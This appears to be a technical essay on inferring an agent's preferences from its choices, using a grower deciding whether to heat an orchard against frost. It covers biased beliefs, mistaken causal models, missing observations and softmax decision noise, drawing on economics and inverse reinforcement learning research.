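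An agent who underestimates a risk looks indifferent to it. A grower with a c of 0.6 who halves every forecast will leave the heaters off even when frost is forecast with certainty. The observer would conclude that c is above 1, meaning that the grower would rather lose the whole crop than heat the orchard for a night.

The same mistake is possible with pleasant outcomes. Film distributors sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which audiences ought to take as a bad sign. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a study by Brown and colleagues of 1,303 films, in which films released this way earned 10 to 30 percent more than comparable films that critics had reviewed. This suggests that audiences expected too much of them. An observer who assumed the audiences' expectations were accurate would conclude that people liked these films more than they did.

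The distortion is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the grower will do with the same forecasts and heaters, because a c of 0.25 with the forecast at face value gives the same predictions as a c of 0.5 with the forecast doubled. But if the government introduces a subsidy worth a tenth of the crop for each night of heating, the grower's c falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the heaters go on at a forecast of 0.2. The observer thinks that c has fallen from 0.25 to 0.15 and expects heating from 0.15 upwards. The prediction is further off if, instead, someone persuades the grower to trust the forecast. The heaters then stay off until the forecast reaches 0.5, while the observer still expects them to go on at 0.25.

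### Errors over many steps

When a choice affects the distant future, a small error in the probabilities can cause a large error in the utilities. Suppose a frost would kill the trees rather than destroying a single crop. The trees produce a crop worth 1 every year until they die. Without protection, they have a chance q of dying each winter, after that year's harvest. Protection always works and costs c a year.

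If the grower never protects the trees, the value V of a living orchard satisfies V = 1 + β(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − β + βq). Protecting the trees every year is worth (1 − c)/(1 − β). Comparing the two, the grower protects the trees when

c ≤ βq / (1 − β + βq).

With β = 0.95 and q = 0.01, protection is worthwhile up to a c of 0.16. If the grower believes that q is 0.02, it is worthwhile up to 0.28. An error of one percentage point in q therefore moves the limit on c by almost 12 percentage points. If frost could destroy only one year's crop, the same error would move the limit by just one point. The effect is larger here because every future harvest depends on the trees surviving each winter before it.

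Similar errors can arise even if the agent's beliefs are accurate, because the observer has to estimate the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that a transition model based on too few data, or on data that leave out relevant situations, can compound errors in the estimated rewards. If every grower in the records protected their trees, the observer has no unprotected winters from which to estimate q. Model-free methods don't solve this problem if the observer wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment, which requires a model of the new transition probabilities.

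### McDonald's and Burger King

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, found this kind of distortion when they studied where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in the UK between 1991 and 1995. McDonald's had been in the country since 1974, and Burger King only since 1988. They wanted to infer what determined each chain's profits, including how much competition reduced them.

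Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a puzzle in the data. Burger King was much less likely to open a restaurant in a district where it already had some, but the number of McDonald's restaurants there made almost no difference. McDonald's, however, did respond to the number of Burger King restaurants. Two chains that sell similar food should take customers from each other, so it was odd that only one seemed to respond to the other.

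Standard models could not explain this. Such models usually assume an equilibrium in which each firm chooses its best strategy given the others' strategies (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*). Perhaps the chains knew something about the districts that the data left out, or a nearby McDonald's brought Burger King some benefit that made up for the competition. Burger King might also have misjudged what McDonald's would do. Aguirregabiria and Magesan built a model that allowed for all three explanations.

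Testing Burger King's beliefs required variables that affected its choices only through what it expected McDonald's to do. The test used two. The number of restaurants McDonald's had in the district the year before affects McDonald's cost of opening another one, and the distance to the nearest McDonald's in another district affects how cheaply McDonald's can run a restaurant there. Neither directly affects Burger King's profits for a given number of McDonald's restaurants this year.

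A simplified version with a single period shows how such a test can work. Let B be the chance, in Burger King's view, that McDonald's will open a restaurant in a district. Burger King's own gain from opening one is a − bB, where b measures the harm from competition. Now compare districts that are near to existing McDonald's restaurants, far from them, or in between. The difference in gain between near and far districts, divided by the difference between middle and far districts, is

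(B_near − B_far) / (B_middle − B_far),

because a and b cancel. If Burger King is a softmax agent, the observer can estimate this ratio from how often it opened restaurants in each kind of district. The observer can also calculate the ratio that accurate beliefs would give, using the openings by McDonald's. If McDonald's opened restaurants in 10 percent of the far districts, 20 percent of the middle ones and 40 percent of the near ones, the ratio should be 3. If Burger King's choices imply a ratio of 1.5, its beliefs are biased, whatever a and b are.

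This test can't detect every bias. If Burger King halved all three probabilities, the ratio would still be 3. For the same reason, the test misses the grower who doubles every forecast.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan's test clearly rejected the hypothesis that Burger King's beliefs were unbiased, but did not reject the same hypothesis for McDonald's. Burger King mostly underestimated the chance that McDonald's would open a second restaurant in a district where it already had one. Because the choices reveal beliefs only up to an unknown zero and unit, estimating both beliefs and profits required a further assumption. An early version of the study assumed that each chain had accurate beliefs about places close to its rival's existing restaurants, and did not restrict its beliefs about more distant places.

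When Aguirregabiria and Magesan instead imposed unbiased beliefs everywhere, the estimated effect of competition had a "substantial attenuation bias", so competition seemed less harmful than it was. The simplified version shows why. Suppose b is 3, and McDonald's opens restaurants with probability 0.1 in the far districts and 0.4 in the near ones, but Burger King thinks the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Burger King's expected gain from opening a restaurant is then 0.3 lower in the near districts. An observer who assumes that Burger King knew the true probabilities divides this 0.3 by the difference between them, which is also 0.3, and concludes that b is 1 instead of 3.

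Accurate beliefs would have increased Burger King's profits by almost 3 percent in 1991 and by practically nothing in 1995. This fits the idea that firms in a new market learn, although an observer with only the early data would still have got the wrong answer.

Aguirregabiria and Jeon also describe Erhao Xie's study of how KFC and McDonald's in China decide which restaurants to keep open 24 hours. KFC had biased beliefs about what McDonald's would do. Xie calculated that assuming accurate beliefs would bias the estimated effect of the chains' decisions on each other downward by more than 50 percent.

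### Asking the agent

An observer who asks the grower for the chance of frost doesn't need to assume the grower is right. The grower who doubles every forecast would answer 0.6 and 0.4, and these answers give the correct range for c.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for measuring expectations in this way. Like other critics of rational expectations, he points out that information is costly to gather and process. He also objects to surveys that ask for a single prediction instead of probabilities. A grower who predicts no frost might think the chance of frost is 0.05 or 0.45, and with a c of 0.25 those two probabilities lead to different choices. Many business surveys don't even ask for a number. According to Aguirregabiria and Jeon, the German Ifo survey asks firms only whether they expect their production to increase, stay roughly the same or decrease.

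Surveys have shown how much people's beliefs can differ. *The formation of subjective house price expectations* (2025) uses answers from almost 2,800 people in 364 local housing markets in the UK. People relied more on local conditions where house prices were more volatile, and how much they relied on each signal also depended on their financial sophistication and their incentives to be informed. Two people in the same town may therefore expect different house prices there. An observer who assumed that both held the same probabilities would have to attribute any difference in their choices to a difference in what they want.

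In Landier and Thesmar's study of French entrepreneurs, which Aguirregabiria and Jeon summarise, those who were more optimistic about their businesses tended to use more short-term debt, which is riskier than long-term debt. The survey answers suggest that optimism could explain this choice. Without the survey, an observer might have thought that these entrepreneurs simply liked taking risks.

Stated probabilities can still be inaccurate measures of belief, partly because people round them. If the grower rounds to the nearest ten percent, an answer of 0.3 could stand for anything from 0.25 to 0.35, and 0.2 for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. After one evening of each kind, the observer can conclude only that c is between 0.15 and 0.35, a range twice as wide as it would be without rounding.

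The answer may also depend on how and when the observer asks. A grower might give the crop a 0.8 chance of surviving but, when asked about loss instead, a 0.3 chance of being lost. A grower who has just spent a cold night lighting heaters might also remember the risk as greater than it seemed at the time. An observer who used the remembered probability would overestimate c, because the grower's choice was based on a lower one.

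Agents may also have reasons to hide what they think. Burger King would not want to tell a survey where it expects McDonald's to expand if McDonald's might read the results. Experimental economists deal with this by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. One such rule pays 1 − (x − outcome)², where x is the stated chance of frost and the outcome is 1 for frost and 0 otherwise. If the grower believes that the chance is p, the expected payment is

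p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

Its slope with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the payment is highest when x = p.

This works if the grower maximises the expected payment and is neutral towards risk, so the observer has to assume something about the grower's utilities to measure the grower's beliefs. A grower who worries about losing the crop might overstate the chance of frost to receive more money on nights when the crop is lost. The observer must also be able to check what happened, which is easy in a laboratory but often costly in a survey. When Nyarko and Schotter paid laboratory subjects to forecast their opponents' moves, the forecasts differed substantially from how the opponents had played. Armantier and colleagues used a scoring rule outside the laboratory, in a survey about inflation. Honest answers could reduce firms' profits so much that compensating the firms would be extremely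 expensive, and in 2018 Aguirregabiria and Jeon knew of no attempt to do so.

Even honest survey answers rarely cover everything the observer needs. A small Markov decision process can have hundreds of transition probabilities, and a survey might ask about three or four. The observer then has to assume the rest or estimate them from the choices along with the utilities.

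## Setting the agent's causal model

Suppose the grower has honestly told the observer the chance of frost on every recorded evening. To infer c, the observer still needs to know the grower's causal model, including what the grower thinks the heaters do and what the grower looks at before deciding.

Researchers usually draw a causal model as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, survey research on how people form such models. They point out that the missing arrows matter most, because they rule out direct effects, while an arrow only allows for one.

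### Seeing an action and taking it

P(frost | heaters on) is the chance of frost for someone who sees that a neighbour's heaters are on. P(frost | do(heaters on)) is the chance of frost if someone switches the heaters on regardless of the weather. We compute the second probability by deleting every arrow into the action in the causal graph, fixing the action's value and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this graph surgery.

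Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, illustrates the difference with bets on a Mr Kane's earnings. Someone who learns that Mr Kane chose to go to college and earned a degree might bet that he makes more than $100,000 a year. The same person might refuse that bet if somebody had forced Mr Kane to get the degree, because the degree would no longer be evidence of his ability.

Suppose a new owner takes over an orchard and finds records of heating and frost, but not of forecasts. The previous owner lit the heaters on 40 percent of evenings, mostly when the forecast was bad. Frost came on 60 percent of the heated evenings and 10 percent of the others, or 30 percent overall. Heaters don't change the weather, so the chance of frost is also 0.3 if the new owner, who never reads forecasts, leaves them off. But an owner who mistakes the correlation in the records for an effect of heating will think that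 leaving the heaters off lowers the chance to 0.1. If c is 0.2, this owner never heats the orchard, even though heating would be better. An observer who assumes that the owner has the right causal model will conclude that c is above 0.3.

An agent with the right causal model maximises its causal expected utility, Σ P(outcome | do(action)) × utility. The new owner maximises the correlational version, Σ P(outcome | action) × utility. Some philosophers defend evidential decision theory, a rule of this second kind, so an agent may use it on purpose. The two sums are equal if the agent sees everything that influenced the recorded actions. For example, if the previous owner acted only on the forecast and the new owner reads it too, the old heating decisions give the new owner no further evidence about frost.

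People mostly respect the distinction between observing an action and intervening on it, according to Ambuehl and colleagues. In an experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman, participants judged whether a third variable was present. Some believed that the action caused this variable, and others that the variable caused the action. When participants observed the action, both groups gave the same answers. When someone chose or forced the action, the group who believed that it caused the variable thought the variable more likely to be present than the other group did.

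### What the grower thinks protection does

The grower lit the heaters when the chance of frost was 0.3 and left them off when it was 0.2. These choices put c between 0.2 and 0.3 only if the grower thinks the heaters always work. If the grower thinks they work half the time, protecting the crop has an expected utility of 1 − c − p/2 and doing nothing has 1 − p, so the grower protects when p/2 is at least c. The same two choices then put c between 0.10 and 0.15. In that case, an observer who assumes the grower thinks the heaters always work will estimate c at about twice its true value.

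A grower who trusts the heaters but halves every forecast would make the same choices as one who trusts the forecast but doubts the heaters. A bet on the weather could distinguish them. If the forecast chance of frost is 0.3, the grower who doubts the heaters would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is frost, while the one who doubts the forecast would pay up to 0.15.

The observer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that protection does nothing and that the grower knows this. Lighting the heaters would then be worth 1 − c − p and leaving them off 1 − p, so lighting them is at least as good only if c is zero or less. The grower lit them at 0.3, so c must be at most 0, and left them off at 0.2, so c must be at least 0. Heating therefore appears to cost exactly nothing, which makes the two options equally good on every evening, and the observer can no longer explain why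 the grower treated the two evenings differently. With strict inequalities, like those of Hansen and colleagues, there is no solution. If the observer had seen only the evening at 0.3, a negative c would fit too, and the grower would seem to enjoy running the heaters for its own sake.

### Fitting the wrong graph to correct data

Agents can hold mistaken causal beliefs even with unlimited, accurate data. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, studies an agent who has long-run data on every variable but combines the frequencies according to a graph R of its own:

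p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁ in R) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ in R).

The product can be wrong even though every factor on the right is a true frequency, because the graph determines which variables the agent takes into account at each step.

Spiegler's best-known example is the Dieter's Dilemma. A woman can take a supplement that hides a symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease. The true graph is supplement → symptom ← disease, but she believes supplement → symptom → disease. Suppose she is ill in half of all weeks, and the symptom appears only in weeks when she is ill and hasn't taken the supplement. If she has never taken it, she has been ill in every week with the symptom and in no week without it. She therefore thinks the supplement would cut her chance of illness from 0.5 to zero.

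Once she starts taking the supplement, in some weeks she is ill without the symptom, which makes the supplement look less effective. If she takes it in a share s of weeks, she perceives a benefit of 0.5/(1 + s). Suppose a healthy week is worth 1 to her and the supplement costs 0.4. If she never took it, it would look worth 0.5 and she would start, but if she always took it, it would look worth 0.25 and she would cut back. When she takes it in a quarter of weeks, the perceived benefit equals the cost, so she has no reason to change. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, because her choices produce data that, seen through her graph, justify those choices.

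An observer who knows that the supplement is worthless, and assumes that she knows it too, would have to conclude that she enjoys taking it just enough to offset the cost. An observer who knew her graph could use the same records to work out that she perceives a benefit of 0.4, and correctly infer the cost. Asking her for probabilities might not reveal the mistake, because she knows how often the symptom appears with and without the supplement, and how often she is ill when it appears. She also expects to be ill in 20 percent of weeks with the supplement and 60 percent without, which averages out to the correct 50 percent.

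Her average is right because her graph is what Spiegler calls perfect, meaning that any two variables with arrows into the same third variable are also directly linked to each other. Spiegler proved in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that average estimates are always correct if and only if the agent's graph is perfect. Even with a perfect graph, the estimated effect of an action can be badly wrong. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Eliaz and co-authors about chains such as salt → blood pressure → lifespan. Even if salt and lifespan are unrelated, someone who fits this chain to the data can infer a correlation of up to 0.5 between them. With enough intermediate steps, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

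Some other wrong graphs do no harm. If the dieter had compared weeks with the supplement and weeks without, she would have found no difference in her health. Spiegler, in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, points out that repeated measurement protects an agent whose graph has a single arrow from action to outcome. Acting on a mistake can also protect the agent by changing the data, as Spiegler (2021) notes in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*. The new owner who leaves the heaters off every evening will soon have records in which 30 percent of unheated evenings ended in frost. The old correlation will be gone from the data, so the owner's estimate will be right.

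An agent may also leave out a variable. Schumacher and Thysen describe a marketer who decides whether to make cold calls. The calls inform customers but damage the firm's reputation, and the marketer overlooks the damage. An observer who assumed that the marketer knew about the damage would think the marketer expected a smaller benefit from the calls, and so would underestimate how much the marketer dislikes making them. People who ignore a variable from the start may never learn from experience that it matters, as Hanna and co-authors found among seaweed farmers.

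The evidence that people fit graphs to data as Spiegler describes is mixed. Ambuehl and Huang asked subjects what would happen under every possible intervention on three variables. The answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of graphs than random answers would be, but the mixture left much of the variation unexplained. In a test of the Dieter's Dilemma, the only graph that could account for subjects' belief that their action worked also implied that it worked entirely through the symptom, which their other answers contradicted. When Ambuehl and Huang changed the set-up, choices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but much less than it predicts. An observer who assumes that an agent has a neat but mistaken graph may therefore also be wrong.

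### Observations missing from the record

The observer may also be wrong about what the agent saw before deciding. Suppose the grower steps outside each evening to check for wind, which keeps cold air from settling, but the records contain only the forecast. On two evenings the forecast chance of frost is 0.25. The grower lights the heaters on the still evening, after putting the chance at 0.4, and leaves them off on the windy one, after putting it at 0.1, so c could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. An observer who assumes that the grower is an exact maximiser who saw only the forecast would conclude that the grower was indifferent on both evenings and that c is 0.25.

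*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An observer using a standard method would conclude that treatment B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The data fit this account and the true one equally well, so the observer has to decide whether to assume that the doctors chose correctly or that the records are complete.

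Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much missing information it would take to make their actions look optimal. They give each patient's course of treatment its own adjustment zₙ to the reward function and solve

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to a total mismatch between recorded and optimal actions of at most ζ.

The method does this in two phases. It first fits one reward function to all the recorded decisions as well as it can, then freezes that function and finds the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining behaviour. This order keeps the adjustments from explaining anything that the recorded observations already can. The method also restricts the form of the adjustments. Otherwise, it could make every zₙ tiny and multiply it by a huge weight, and the size of zₙ would mean nothing. Each adjustment is a weighted sum of bumps centred on particular recorded states, and its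 size is the sum of the absolute weights.

They tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. The adjustments were larger when more information was missing, and leaving out unimportant features made little difference. The adjustments also separated cases according to the hidden circumstances behind the decisions. The method cannot recover the missing observations. It also relies on similar recorded situations leading to different actions, so it would not detect the grower who always doubles the forecast.

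### Asking about causes

An observer who doesn't want to guess the agent's causal model can ask the agent for it, but the form of the question matters. In Ambuehl and Huang's experiment, subjects had 100 rounds of experience with three variables. Their numerical answers about what each intervention would do predicted their choices well. The arrows they drew between the variables predicted neither their choices nor their numerical answers. However, the number of questions needed grows quickly with the number of variables, and a question may alert people to a possible cause they had ignored.

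Letting people explain in their own words avoids both problems but leaves the observer to interpret the answers. Andre and co-authors asked people what had caused a rise in inflation, and had two research assistants turn each reply into a graph. The assistants produced the same graph 51 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of the time when one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect.

### Deriving the causal model from choices

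Economists have also proved theorems about when choices alone reveal an agent's causal model. The theorems differ mainly in which choices the observer needs to see.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) uses preferences between interventions. The agent can set any variable that the model explains, and can make an intervention conditional, as in "if the forecast is bad, light the heaters; otherwise do nothing". If the grower is indifferent between lighting the heaters and lighting them with a guarantee that the crop survives, the observer can infer that the grower expects the heaters to save the crop anyway. In general, if the agent is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting both Y to y and Z to z, the agent acts as if the first intervention already makes Z equal to z.

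Halpern and Piermont proved that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility with some causal model, some probabilities for outside factors and some utility function. One axiom rules out circular causation, and another requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. The causal model is unique only if the agent cares about every variable. If the grower doesn't care whether the grass turns white, a guarantee of green grass is worth nothing to the grower, whatever the grower thinks the heaters do to the grass. The axioms also require the agent to be certain of its causal model. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) proves a related theorem for an agent who assigns probabilities to several causal graphs.

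Schenone's observer needs to see the agent choose an intervention, which fixes some variables at particular values, and then bet money on the others. One variable causes another if, with everything else fixed, changing the first alters the agent's bets on the second. Suppose Alex believes that ability affects education and education affects earnings. Changing Mr Kane's ability will change Alex's bets on his earnings, but not if his education is fixed, so ability is only an indirect cause. Schenone meant the theory as a standard for statistical models, not as a description of people. Three yes-or-no variables allow 27 interventions, because each variable can be fixed at yes, fixed at no or left alone. Ambuehl and colleagues consider both Schenone's approach and Halpern and Piermont's impractical for experiments, because subjects would have to make too many choices.

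Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, need to see only how often the agent picks each action, but for many different sets of data. In their main example, a doctor chooses between two drugs for Alzheimer's disease and cares only about patients' health. The doctor has records of two features of the brain, plaques and tangles. Nearly everyone who took drug A had no plaques, and nearly everyone who took drug B had them. The records show these chances of being healthy:

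| | No tangles | Tangles |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A (no plaques) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drug B (plaques) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A quarter of the patients on drug A had tangles, compared with three quarters of those on drug B. A doctor who thinks that the drugs affect tangles puts the chance of health at ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 with drug A and ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4 with drug B, and prescribes A. Another doctor thinks that the tangles came first and influenced which drug each patient received, and so uses the overall share of patients with tangles, one half, for both drugs. This gives a chance of 0.4 with drug A and 0.5 with drug B, so the second doctor prescribes B. An observer who saw the first doctor prescribe A, but assumed the second doctor's causal graph, would conclude that the first doctor wanted patients to be ill.

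The observer can find out which graph a doctor uses by changing the data. If the doctor becomes indifferent between the drugs whenever plaques are unrelated to everything else in the records, the doctor must think the drugs affect health only through plaques. Ellis and Thysen proved that a finite number of well-chosen datasets is enough to identify the doctor's graph if it is perfect and has no confounders (variables that the doctor thinks affect both the treatment and something the treatment changes).

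More generally, the choices reveal which outcome the agent cares about, any confounders, and the shortest causal routes to the outcome from the action and from each confounder. They also determine the utility function, apart from its zero and unit. They don't reveal longer routes that make no difference to the agent's predictions. A doctor who thinks that plaques harm health partly by causing tangles may make the same choices as one who thinks they harm it directly.

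Ellis and Thysen also discuss a firm that is reluctant to hire workers from a minority. The firm may dislike employing them, or it may believe that education determines productivity and that minority workers have less education. Scholarships could change the firm's behaviour in the second case but might not in the first. To infer from the firm's choices which explanation is right, the observer has to assume that the firm never changes its graph and makes no mistakes in fitting it to the data. A historical record like Harold Zurcher's also lacks the variety of datasets that the method needs.

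### Agents that adapt to many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, recover a causal model by watching how an agent adapts when its environment changes. Their observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its best policy after every change that directly alters a variable's value, for example by fixing it. The observer can also mix these changes at random in known proportions. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, the observer can work out from these policies the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

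Their proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the observer knows that c is 0.2 and could cause a frost. The observer tells the grower that they will cause one with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The grower now puts the chance of frost at m + (1 − m)p. If the grower turns on the heaters once m reaches 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.9p = 0.2, and p is about 0.11. To find out whether clouds matter, the observer could clear the sky and repeat this. If the grower now turns on the heaters when m reaches 0.05, p has risen to about 0.16, so a clear sky makes frost more likely.

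Richens and Everitt also allow for slightly suboptimal agents. The errors in the recovered probabilities then grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as it is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links. They conclude that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The dieter could not adapt to those changes, so the theorem cannot be used to recover mistaken graphs like hers.

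The result also requires that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This holds in the one-night frost problem, because heaters don't change the weather, but not in most Markov decision processes, where today's action affects tomorrow's state. The utility function must also be known in advance, so an observer can't use the theorem on its own to find c.

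### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who has seen the agent in only one environment can infer much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment. They call such a system grounded. Even then, the observer may be unable to tell what the system will do elsewhere, because causal models that make the same predictions in the observed environment can make different predictions in another.

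One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two fifths of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 for half. The system must then treat a new group of patients, who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The records don't show how the other three fifths would have responded to either treatment if their blood pressure had been good. Treatment 1 might therefore work for anything from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 percent. The system could believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

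Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, the condition is that treatment 1's advantage among patients who already had good blood pressure, counted as a share of all patients, exceeds the share of patients who didn't have it. The advantage is 20 percent and the share is 60 percent, so the condition fails. If 90 percent of patients had started with good blood pressure and 10 percent had started without it, with the same success rates among the first group, the advantage would be 45 percent. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose treatment 1.

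## Choosing a decision rule: exact or noisy maximisation

An observer who knows the grower's beliefs about frost and heaters must still assume how the grower uses those beliefs to decide. An exact maximiser lights the heaters whenever the perceived chance of frost is above c and never when it is below c.

### How one slip breaks exact maximisation

Suppose the grower protects the crop on one evening when the chance of frost is 0.2, and leaves the heaters off on another when the chance is 0.3. If the grower is an exact maximiser, the first choice implies that c is at most 0.2 and the second that c is at least 0.3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty. Observing more evenings would not help, because new inequalities cannot enlarge the set.

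The grower may have chosen correctly on both evenings, for example if c is 0.25 and the grower actually put the chance of frost at 0.26 on the first evening and 0.24 on the second. Exact maximisation therefore doesn't allow for small errors in the observer's records either.

The set is empty only because the utilities of a full crop and a lost crop are fixed at 1 and 0. If the utilities of a full, a lost and a protected crop are instead unknown numbers f, l and a, protecting at a frost probability of 0.2 requires a ≥ 0.8f + 0.2l, and not protecting at 0.3 requires 0.7f + 0.3l ≥ a. Together these imply l ≥ f, so either the grower would rather lose the crop or all three utilities are equal. If the observer assumes that the grower doesn't want frost damage, only equal utilities remain, which is the trivial utility function that Nielsen and Jensen warned about.

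They avoid it by treating contradictory choices as random deviations from a true utility function. For example, the grower's cost might usually be about 0.25, but 0.18 on one evening and 0.31 on another. One of their two algorithms learns from a batch of recorded choices. The other updates its estimate as new choices come in, which suits an agent whose preferences change over time. In their tests, the algorithms converged towards the true utility function even with very few observations.

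### Deriving the softmax rule

Let the cost on a particular evening be c + e, where e is a random number that averages zero. The grower protects the crop when p is at least c + e, so the chance of protection is the chance that e is no more than p − c. If e follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

P(protect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − c)/λ)).

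The noise scale λ sets how widely e varies. With c = 0.25 and λ = 0.05, the grower protects the crop on 5 percent of evenings when the chance of frost is 0.1, on half of them when it is 0.25, and on 95 percent when it is 0.4. The more that is at stake, the less often the grower chooses against c. As λ approaches zero, the rule approaches exact maximisation, and as λ grows, the probability of protecting the crop approaches one half.

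The same formula in terms of the two options' utilities is

P(protect) = exp((1 − c)/λ) / [exp((1 − c)/λ) + exp((1 − p)/λ)].

With more than two options, the agent chooses each with probability proportional to exp(utility/λ), which is the softmax rule. We can derive this rule by adding an independent random term to each option's utility and letting the agent choose the option with the highest total. The random terms have to follow a Gumbel distribution, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic.

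Using normal variables instead gives the probit rule, which usually fits about as well as softmax. The two rules differ most in rare cases. If both predict protection on 27 percent of evenings at 0.2 and 73 percent at 0.3, then at 0.05 softmax predicts it on 1.8 percent of evenings and probit on 0.7 percent.

The independence of the random terms can matter more. Suppose the grower, who protects the crop on half the evenings when p equals c, installs a second set of heaters identical to the first. Softmax now assigns each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so it predicts that the grower will protect the crop on two thirds of such evenings, although nothing relevant has changed. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, point out that probit, unlike softmax, can allow for correlated utilities.

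### Random errors or hidden reasons

The random term e has two common interpretations. In the first, the cost is always c and the grower sometimes makes mistakes. In the second, e stands for things the grower knows and the observer doesn't, such as a sick child at home or a cheap delivery of fuel. The grower is then an exact maximiser every evening, as Rust assumed Harold Zurcher was. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that the same equations describe an agent with hidden reasons and an agent who gets a bonus for choosing unpredictably.

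Whether we attribute the grower's variable choices to errors or to hidden reasons, the probability of each choice on a single evening is the same, so no record of such evenings favours either interpretation. But which one is right affects what would be good for the grower. Suppose an engineer offers a thermostat that turns on the heaters whenever the chance of frost is at least 0.25. On evenings when the chance is 0.2, a grower with c = 0.25 and λ = 0.05 would light the heaters 27 percent of the time. If these are mistakes, each lowers expected utility by 0.05, and the thermostat would raise it by an average of 0.013 on each such evening.

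If the grower has hidden reasons, lighting the heaters on those evenings was the better choice. The expected utility of choosing freely is then

λ ln[exp(0.8/λ) + exp(0.75/λ)] = 0.816,

while the thermostat, which always leaves the heaters off at 0.2, gives 0.8. It would therefore cost the grower 0.016 an evening. The grower should accept the thermostat in one case and refuse it in the other, and the observer's estimate of c is the same in both.

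Decisions with several steps can sometimes distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the grower has to order fuel in the morning, knowing that the evening's chance of frost will be exactly 0.25. Lighting the heaters and leaving them off will then be equally good on average. Having the fuel is worth nothing to a grower who makes random mistakes, but it is worth λ ln 2, or about 0.035, to one with hidden reasons, because something may happen by evening that makes heating clearly better or worse. A grower who regularly gives up 0.03 to keep this option open probably has hidden reasons, or at least enjoys having a choice.

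### Estimating the cost and the noise

Suppose the observer has records of 100 evenings at 0.2 and 100 at 0.3, and the grower protected the crop on 27 of the first group and 73 of the second. Rearranging the softmax rule gives

ln(protected evenings / unprotected evenings) = (p − c)/λ.

The left side is ln(27/73) = −0.995 at 0.2, and ln(73/27) = 0.995 at 0.3. This gives two equations,

(0.2 − c)/λ = −0.995 and (0.3 − c)/λ = 0.995.

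Adding them shows that c is 0.25, and subtracting one from the other shows that λ is about 0.05. With this many evenings, the 95 percent margin of error for c is about 0.016.

This precision comes partly from assuming that mistakes are rarer when they lose more expected utility. If the grower instead makes the wrong choice on 27 percent of evenings regardless of the loss, every c between 0.2 and 0.3 fits the same record equally well. Observing more evenings of these two kinds would make the softmax estimate look more precise but would not show which assumption is right.

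Under softmax, even aimless behaviour is evidence about an agent's utilities. Villin and colleagues' method for selecting which mazes to observe an agent in often selected mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. If the agent wanders evenly around such a maze, this shows that it values all the places it can reach equally.

### Why noise and the unit of utility are inseparable

The softmax rule depends only on utilities divided by λ, so multiplying all the utilities and λ by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The record above fits a crop worth 1, a heating cost of 0.25 and a λ of 0.05 just as well as a crop worth 20, a heating cost of 5 and a λ of 1. An observer can set the crop's value to 1 and estimate λ, or set λ to 1, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does, and estimate the crop's value.

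This choice is harmless for a single grower, because the cost is a quarter of the crop's value either way, but it matters when the observer compares people. Suppose the observer sets λ to 1 for everyone and finds that the crop is worth 20 to one grower and 10 to a neighbour. The neighbour may care half as much about the crop, or care just as much and be twice as erratic. If an insurer paid compensation in proportion to these estimates, an erratic grower could get half as much as a steady one for the same loss.

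Fixing both the unit and the noise can also distort the estimate of c. If the observer has only the evenings at 0.2, sets the crop's value to 1 and assumes that λ is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.25.

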